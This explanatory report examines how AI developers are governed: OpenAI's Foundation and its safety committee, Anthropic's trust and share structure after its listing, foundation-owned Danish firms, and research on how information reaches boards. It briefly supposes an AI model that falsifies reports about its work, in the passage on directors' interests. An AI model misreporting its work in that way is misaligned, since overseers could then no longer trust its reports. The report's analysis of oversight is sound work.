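The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that a few part-time directors can check a company that develops models this quickly. In September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

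Without its own staff, the SSC has to rely on the people it oversees for nearly everything it knows about a model. But under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, models and employees it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. So if the SSC still lacks staff, the Foundation's directors are largely responsible. They could also hire people who have no career at the company to protect. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and a few dozen safety specialists would cost a small fraction of that.

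The committee also lacked a clear standard for the most dangerous models. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, and the framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but it was working them out in August, when Astra was already close to it. Drug-trial monitors often have rules agreed in advance. Without such rules, directors must argue about the standard and the model at the same time, usually with a launch date approaching.

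Another criticism is that the Foundation's board and the company's board are mostly the same people. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. If all 11 voted, removing a company director would take six votes, and at least four would have to come from people on the company's board. Those people would be judging the decisions of a colleague, and often decisions they had taken part in.

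The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The training may help directors remember which role applies, but it cannot make two boards with nearly the same members disagree. The rule that the SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board is probably more useful, because it guarantees that at least one committee member has not already approved the company's plans as a director.

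Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors who put the mission first. The danger looks fairly small. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

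The directors' outside interests may be a bigger problem. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's first members, hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

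Some of these interests favour caution as well as speed. A bank's chief executive may want OpenAI's next model soon, but would also suffer if it leaked customers' data or falsified reports about its work. A director who owns shares in a supplier has a clearer reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. The Foundation has a similar reason, because it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases.

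### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI responded most directly by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on September 9, 2026. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he became the second Foundation director without a seat on that board. The agreements required two such directors by late October.

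The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The *OpenAI Report Card* described the timing of the appointment as closer to a public relations move, since it came amid an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company under pressure might appoint a well-known skeptic to improve its image, and he would have the same vote on the committee whatever its motives.

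Christiano gives the SSC another member who can read a technical assessment critically, though this doesn't settle whether expert directors generally change what boards do. His appointment does less to relieve the shortage of time and staff. He remains a government adviser, a job in which he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he joined, but there is no public evidence that he influenced the decision.

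The company has also changed how it gathers evidence. On the day it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

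In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their work could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff, provided the committee sees their full findings. If managers summarize the findings first, the directors could miss the warnings, as Blue Bell's directors did.

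### The missing annual report

OpenAI could settle several of these arguments by publishing more. The agreement with Bonta requires the company to issue "fully public reports at least annually" on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published none by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring.

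Even a prompt report might not have covered the SSC. The company, not the Foundation, writes the report, and the agreement does not require it to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when and how the SSC had delayed releases, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in, what staff it had, and the wording of the contract that gives it an approval right. OpenAI could answer most of this without revealing trade secrets. It might have good reasons not to describe a dangerous capability in a delayed model, but it could still give the date and length of each delay.

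The attorneys general can learn more than the public. OpenAI had to give Bonta's office the approval contract. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents. If either inquiry leads to a lawsuit, the SSC's minutes may become public, as Boeing's did, and show whether anyone warned the committee in June.

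## Anthropic's trust and older foundation-controlled companies

OpenAI's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. The outside body at its rival Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that makes the Claude models, has less direct control over products. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It chooses most of the directors, who supervise management. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026.

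Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs its trust until October 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with the agreement attached, which gave outsiders much more information about the arrangement.

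### The trustees

The trust has five seats, for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In October 2026 it had four members. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
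- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Fontaine joined. Anthropic can therefore influence who oversees it, though the trustees make the decision. Trustees serve one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

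None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Bernanke and his colleagues are well placed to notice when a company is avoiding hard questions, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or find their own advisers to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

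### Four seats out of seven

The trust holds a special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Under the 2023 design, the trustees were to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic announced that their appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

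By October the trust's directors were no longer a majority, because one of the four seats it could fill on the seven-seat board was vacant. Its three directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. If the trust's three directors had all wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have decided.

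The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. But the listing also changed who fills the others.

| Seats | Who chose the directors before the listing | Who chooses them now |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust | The trust, but a board committee can object and ask employees to vote |
| Two | Ordinary shareholders | In practice, the seven co-founders |
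| One | Investors with preferred shares | In practice, the seven co-founders |

The co-founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share has no economic value and belongs to the co-founders' holding company. Lichtenberg adds that new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. It lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public investors can buy only Class A shares, which together never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

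The second row of the table may matter most. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of one "designated" director, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. So the trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval, and the founders can fill three. If the two sides disagreed, Anthropic's employees could end up choosing the seventh director.

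OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but they forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, which is a more orderly way to influence the company. They may well care about safety, since many joined for that reason, but most also own shares that would lose value if a major release were late.

### Changing the trust, and enforcing it

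Shareholders' power to amend the trust has also changed. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic did not publish the threshold. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that the unpublished agreement could leave the trustees with no real power, even if nobody had intended that.

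After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors can no longer vote the trustees aside, because they can't outvote the founders on anything, but the trustees can still be overruled by the people they are supposed to check. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or about 1.4% of the company if Lichtenberg's figures are right. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, that stake would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal motive to put profit first but does not remove it.

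The trust could become much stronger once the Class F share lapses, because the founders would lose their built-in majority while the Class T share has no expiry date. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. On this reading, the trustees' main role is to look after the company once its founders have left, and the founders will be in charge during the years when they expect AI to become most dangerous.

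Outside shareholders have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement. To sue over it, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. A stake that large in Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation need only $2 million of stock to sue over the board's duty to balance profit against its public purpose. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but if the trustees did nothing, the other two would often have no reason to object.

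### Who decides on a release

The trust cannot directly order Anthropic to stop a dangerous product. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. When Bernanke was appointed in July, Anthropic (2026) nonetheless described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." Both statements can be true, because the trustees advise the company and choose the directors who supervise its managers.

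Anthropic's main rules on dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A revision in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The new version relies more on published plans and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and explains why it thinks its precautions are adequate.

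Under the earlier policy, any revision needed approval from the directors, who had to consult the trust first. The trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Both bodies presumably had a chance to object to the revision that loosened the company's best-known safety commitment, but it went ahead.

Sharma explains that under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a plan to develop or release a model can proceed. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

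The exception is well chosen, because a company in a race can justify almost anything by arguing that somebody else will do it anyway. Here, people with no money at stake have to accept that argument before the company can act on it. But the requirement applies only when a report relies heavily on the argument, and management writes the reports. If executives conclude, even too optimistically, that a model is acceptably safe in absolute terms, they do not need the trustees' approval. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals before it proceeds.

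The prospectus describes a more routine process for each release. A team of specialists tests whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to release it, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had appointed. Frazier had looked for a rule that the directors must make the final decision, but he told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for that.

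Suppose Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees thought it too dangerous. If the Risk Report did not rely on other companies' behavior, the trustees could not veto the release. They would have to persuade the directors to order a delay, which takes four votes if all seven attend, so all four of the trust's appointees would have to agree. The trustees could replace any who refused except the designated director, whose removal the nominating committee could refer to the employees. This might take weeks, and by then customers would probably be using the model. The trust is much better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping a launch.

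### Has either body held anything back?

There is no public record of Anthropic's board or trust delaying, restricting or stopping a model. The company has held models back, but management appears to have made the known decisions. In the summer of 2022, before the trust existed and before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a version of Claude ready and chose not to launch it. In April 2026 it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to selected organizations so they could repair their software first. Anthropic presented this as the company's decision and did not credit the directors or the trustees.

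That was a real restriction on a valuable product, and no regulator had ordered it. The trustees may have encouraged it in private, or Amodei may have known that they would. But there is at least some evidence in favor of OpenAI's safety committee, because its chair testified under oath that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Nobody has given comparable testimony about Anthropic, and no lawsuit has made its board minutes public.

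The trustees can complain in public through the commentary that ends Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. Writing about the company's progress toward its mission in the foreword, Daniela Amodei says she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Future reports would give readers more evidence if they listed each Risk Report that the trust had approved or sent back.

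A three-month delay would be expensive but would not threaten Anthropic's survival. Sharma recommends that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, because directors cannot use their power to delay it if doing so would bankrupt the company. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, nearly eight times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and it can pay for that only if sales keep growing very fast. A two-year delay might therefore threaten the company's survival, and the directors would know that when they voted on a shorter one.

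### A century of foundation ownership

Anthropic's trust is only a few years old, so it has little history to judge. In northern Europe, nonprofit foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The founder of the Danish brewer Carlsberg left it to the Carlsberg Foundation in the 1880s, and the foundation still has most of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

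Economists once expected such companies to do badly, because nobody at the foundation gets rich if the company does well. To examine why they do not, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. They attributed this to foundation directors behaving more like demanding owners when they are not also running the business.

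OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members, and that kind of closeness was associated with weaker results in Denmark. Anthropic's trustees are more distant from the company because they are not its directors or managers. But Thomsen and Hansmann measured profitability, and a foundation that acts like a demanding owner may push for more sales as readily as for more caution.

Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse financially than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, used accounts from Danish companies generally and found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less than other companies, replaced their managers less often, kept the same owner for longer and were more likely to survive.

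Founders tend to give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so some of these companies would probably have lasted under any owner. None of the three studies measured product safety. They did not count recalls, injuries, regulators' warnings or delayed launches, so they cannot show whether foundation ownership makes a company more careful about what it sells.

A foundation that controls a company restrains a harmful product only if its purpose or its own financial interest gives it a reason to. Foundation ownership might make restraint more likely, because a company with little debt can afford a recall, and an owner that plans to keep the company for 50 years can expect to face any lawsuits. But companies can last a long time while selling harmful products, as cigarette makers have. Carlsberg's foundation spends its share of the brewer's profits on science and has no mission to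 reduce the harm that alcohol causes.

Novo Nordisk's history supports this caution. In 2017 the company agreed to pay about $58 million to settle US Justice Department claims over Victoza, a diabetes drug. The FDA had required Novo Nordisk to warn doctors about a possible risk of a rare thyroid cancer, and the department alleged that the company's sales representatives had played down the warning. The company did not admit wrongdoing. Foundation control did not prevent an accusation much like the one Merck faced over Vioxx. A single case cannot show whether such accusations are rarer at foundation-owned companies, and nobody seems to have made the comparison.

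In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors agreed to leave because the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to replace more of the board than they would accept. The foundation thought they had been too slow to respond to the American market for weight-loss drugs, where a rival was overtaking the company. Its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation had enough votes to replace the board and a large financial stake, and it used its power to try to improve sales. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lack that motive. They also have less power, because they can replace only the directors they chose.

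### Does profit wear such structures down?

Critics doubt that any structure can hold out for long against the money now at stake in AI. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way it could fail, which they called "amoral drift", in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its costly precautions offers $110. A small shareholder may value the precautions, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she gains $10 a share by selling and wouldn't save the precautions by refusing. If every shareholder reasons this way, the bidder takes over the company and drops them.

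Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by turning him down, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests before they sell.

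*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that their structures were unlikely to withstand the pressure to make a profit. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, had similarly argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that even inventive structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, and that companies' own arrangements could not replace public regulation.

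The original form of the argument hardly applies to Anthropic today, because a bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still have neither the founders' 50.1% nor the trust's seats. The Danish foundations are also encouraging, since they have kept control of some companies for over a century, through wars and several generations of managers. When Carlsberg needed capital for acquisitions in 2007, its foundation changed its rules to allow it to own as little as a quarter of the shares, but it still had to keep a majority of the votes. Profit pressure can also be weaker than critics expect. For example, Veeva Systems, a software company, was already listed when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021.

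A company can drift from its mission without a takeover, though. Anthropic competes for customers with companies that may take fewer precautions. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, suggested to the Associated Press that competition from open Chinese models could lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. Anthropic's researchers can leave for a rival, and Amazon and Google are business partners as well as investors. Customers, researchers and partners can all influence the company without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. The Danish foundations that own beer and insulin makers face no pressure that acts as quickly, which is a good reason not to expect the same record in AI.

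Some critics believe that drift has already begun. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarizes a claim that Anthropic's leaders once gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did so. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, which fits the same pattern. Its defenders can answer that in 2023 the company could hope that competitors and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it knew that most had not. A company at the frontier may also do more for safety than one that has dropped out.

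Outsiders can't easily tell drift from learning in any one decision, because a sincere change of mind looks the same as a convenient one. The direction of many decisions is better evidence. If new information were the only reason for revising the rules, some revisions should make them stricter and require the company to give up something significant. Anthropic can cite its restriction of Mythos Preview as an example, although that decision covered a single model and did not bind the company to do the same next time. The rule that the trust must approve any argument from relative risk is stricter than what came before, but outsiders don't know whether it has made Anthropic give up anything yet.

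Having no shares protects the trustees from greed, but they would still find this kind of drift hard to resist. They would hear from well-informed executives, whom they like and trust, that releasing the next model serves humanity, so they would not see it as a choice between safety and money. Kreps made a similar point about the "echo chambers" of Silicon Valley, where people believe that "what they're doing is for the good of humanity."

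### Google DeepMind and xAI

Two other leading developers, Google DeepMind and xAI, have no comparable body above them. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights, much as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind's safety councils consist of employees and get their authority from management. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported, and it became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls, in February 2026. The directors of Alphabet and SpaceX could legally halt a model, as almost any board could, but if the founders disagreed, no trustee or foundation would have the votes to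 support the directors.

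## What directors are told

Control by a trust or a nonprofit changes who chooses the directors, but it doesn't give them any more information about the product. Nearly everything a board learns comes from executives, who decide which results go into the board's papers, how to describe them and when directors see them. Executives also care what the directors conclude, because the board sets their pay and can dismiss them.

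Directors could ask an engineer or a laboratory manager directly, but they would have to know which one to ask, and that person's career depends on the executives. They would also need to suspect that something was missing. A director who reads that a sanitation audit went well can't tell from this that the company also has a run of positive listeria tests.

Warnings can get lost on the way to the board without anyone meaning to hide them. A fifty-page test report might become a two-page memo for a vice president, then one line on a slide for directors. Each person who shortens it cuts whatever seems least important, probably starting with the doubts and exceptions that directors need most when judging a danger.

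### Why a tougher board can know less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* how the obvious remedy, stricter supervision of management, can backfire. In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors, which can mean making a decision in the chief executive's place. It does both jobs better when it is well informed. The chief executive has information the directors lack and wants their advice without their interference, and so may tell a stricter board less.

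In outline, the model has four steps:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive decides whether to share the information.
3. The board decides how hard to monitor. Informed directors monitor harder, because they can do more with control, and independent directors monitor harder still.
4. The directors either take over the decision or leave it to the chief executive, with whatever advice they can give.

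At the second step, the chief executive considers what could happen at the third. In a simplified version, suppose the board's advice is worth *A* to the chief executive and keeping control of the decision is worth *L*. If sharing the information raises the chance of losing control from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the chief executive will share it only if *A* is greater than (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chief executive gains *A* = 3 from the board's advice and loses *L* = 10 if the board steps in, and that any uninformed board steps in 10% of the time. A friendly board steps in 30% of the time once informed. Sharing information with it raises the chief executive's expected loss by 2 but brings advice worth 3, so the chief executive shares. A tough board would step in 60% of the time once informed. Sharing would raise the expected loss by 5, so the chief executive says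 nothing, and the tough board steps in 10% of the time, a third as often as the friendly one.

Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board somewhat friendly to management. The case for independence is stronger in countries such as Germany, where large companies have one board to manage and another to supervise. A later paper, *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, also found that rules meant to strengthen monitoring can do harm. In its model, powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may prefer more monitoring than shareholders do.

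At Boeing, however, the chief executive was not candid even with a friendly board. According to David Calhoun, the board had never seriously questioned Dennis Muilenburg's strategy, yet Muilenburg's first email to the directors after the Lion Air crash did not mention the MCAS software. In the model, a chief executive shares information to get useful advice, and Muilenburg probably did not expect the directors to help him with flight controls. If *A* is close to zero, the chief executive has little reason to confide in any board, whether friendly or tough.

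The trade-off also applies only to information that the chief executive is free to withhold. If a company's rules require that directors see every positive contamination test, the chief executive cannot choose whether to share the results, and the board loses none of that information by being strict.

### The minutes of eleven companies

Researchers rarely see what directors hear in ordinary meetings. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is an exception, because it uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies. The government wholly owned nine of them and held about half the shares of the other two. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, over one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. They record what each person said and reveal much more than American minutes usually do.

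Schwartz-Ziv sorted the 2,459 decisions and updates by subject and by what the directors did. Management offered boards more than one option in only 1% of decisions. Boards wholly or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of decisions, and in only 1% of those about the business itself. At the average company, directors asked for more information or a further update on 8% of the issues they discussed, with a range of 1% to 21% across companies. They took some initiative of their own on 8.1% of issues.

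Because each meeting covered several issues, these low rates still meant that in 63% of meetings the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive at least once. But they were most active on audits, purchasing and personnel. One board spent parts of two meetings on which employees should get company cars. At a company that had to replace a major strategic partner, by contrast, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

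The figure for how often boards see only one option is more worrying than the one for disagreement, because directors who see one proposal don't learn what management turned down. At Boeing, the rejected options included a backup system that could have detected a false sensor reading. A board may approve nearly everything because the chief executive has already dropped whatever the directors would reject, or because the directors settled their differences before the vote.

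Two companies in the study asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. At the first, a director asked about the cost, the chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The second board received a detailed breakdown but still wanted to know who would qualify and which jobs the company would refill. It approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting the answers. A count of votes would not show that only the second board knew what it was approving.

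The minutes also contain a clear case of a chief executive withholding information from the board. This chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at daily operations. The operating figures that the board regularly received became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree that they wanted someone else. They told the chief executive, and the company announced only that the chief executive had accepted another job.

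The study has several limitations. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and had no financial stake in the company's success. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active. The minutes leave out private conversations, and one person did all the coding. But the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and makeup, and interviews with directors of large American companies had found the same reluctance to confront the chief executive. The exact percentages probably don't apply to Merck or OpenAI, but the pattern of one proposal, few questions and almost no refusals may well be common. The study did not examine how boards handled dangerous products.

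### When outside directors help

If directors depend on what others tell them, adding outsiders to a board should help most at companies that outsiders can easily understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this in *When are outside directors effective?*. This is hard to test because companies choose their own directors, often in response to how well they are doing. A struggling company may add independent directors to reassure investors, for example, and a simple comparison would then make the directors appear to have caused the trouble.

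A rule change offered a way around the problem. Between 1999 and 2003, the stock exchanges and Congress required listed companies to have audit committees made up only of independent directors, and then boards with an independent majority. Some companies already complied in 2000, while others had to add independent directors whether or not they wanted them. Duchin and colleagues compared how the two groups' performance changed between 2000 and 2005.

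They ranked a company as harder to understand if few professional analysts forecast its earnings, if those analysts disagreed widely, or if their forecasts turned out to be far off. Averaged over all companies, adding independent directors made no clear difference to performance. But the average combined two opposite effects, which *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) summarizes for a 10% increase in the proportion of independent directors, or roughly one seat on a board of ten.

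| Measure of performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (profit relative to assets) | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual return on the shares | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

These are large effects for one director. The drop in market value at opaque companies is nearly twice the gain at transparent ones, so a rule that adds independent directors everywhere could do real damage at some companies. Companies seem to have taken little account of this, since the proportion of independent directors was only 2.7% lower in the most opaque quarter of companies than in the most transparent quarter.

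Tung points out that analysts' difficulties are only a rough guide to directors', since directors can see internal papers that analysts can't. Executives also influence the forecasts through the guidance they give analysts, so a company may be opaque partly because its managers want it to be. We can't tell from the study whether outsiders did badly because executives withheld information, as Adams and Ferreira would predict, or because the business was complicated. And because the study measured financial performance, an independent director who delayed a profitable but dangerous product might show up in the data as a failure.

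Companies can become more transparent, though. Tung cites research finding that Indian companies improved their accounts when foreign banks entered their markets, apparently because they wanted better loan terms. Directors have far more power over a company than a prospective lender does. If they refused to approve a launch until they had test results they could understand, managers would have a strong reason to produce them.

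### How a warning gets lost

A warning may never reach the board even if most managers behave well. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers' warnings must pass through five layers of management, and the manager at each layer passes on 80% of the warnings received. The board would then hear only about 33% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though no single manager looks like an obstacle.

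Suppose the company also has a safety officer who hears every warning directly and independently reports 80% of them to the board. The board then misses a warning only if both routes fail, which happens 13% of the time (0.67 × 0.2).

| Arrangement | Warnings that reach the board |
|---|---|
| Five managers, each passing on 80% | 33% |
| The same, plus a safety officer who hears every warning | 87% |
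| The same, plus a safety officer who hears only what the first three managers pass on | 48% |
| Five managers, each passing on 95%, and no safety officer | 77% |

The third row matters most for anyone designing such a job, because a safety officer who reports to the board but gets information from senior managers misses most of what they leave out. The last row suggests that a company could do nearly as well by persuading ordinary managers to speak up, although that is probably harder than appointing one person.

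Managers in a real company tend to share the same pressures, so if one of them suppresses bad news about a launch, the next probably will too. Managers also soften warnings instead of dropping them. And if everyone passed on everything, directors would face the same problem as Boeing's board, which received many reports about quality before the door plug accident but still seems to have missed the one weakness that mattered.

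### Direct lines and internal audit

A direct line from safety staff to the board is the cheapest of the usual remedies, but its value depends heavily on who can dismiss the safety officer. If the chief executive sets the officer's pay and decides on promotions, the officer may give the board much the same account as the chief executive would. A board can reduce this risk by making those decisions itself and by meeting the officer without other executives present.

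By late 2025, most AI companies had not publicly described having an executive dedicated to risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median company scored 18% overall and zero for having a risk executive. Anthropic scored highest on that criterion, with 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. The scores cover only written policies, so a company with a good but undocumented system would score badly. Several companies have changed their policies since.

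Anthropic's high score probably reflects its Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer helps decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, so telling the board that an assessment was inadequate would mean criticizing a decision the officer helped make. Someone who had no part in the decision could speak more freely.

Internal audit is a team of employees who check the company's controls and report to the board instead of to management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the team's separate reporting line to the board's audit committee as a way to avoid conflicts of interest with the business. The head of the team proposes what to examine and the board approves the plan, so directors have some say in what they will find out. At Blue Bell, an auditor could have compared the laboratory's results with what managers had told the board.

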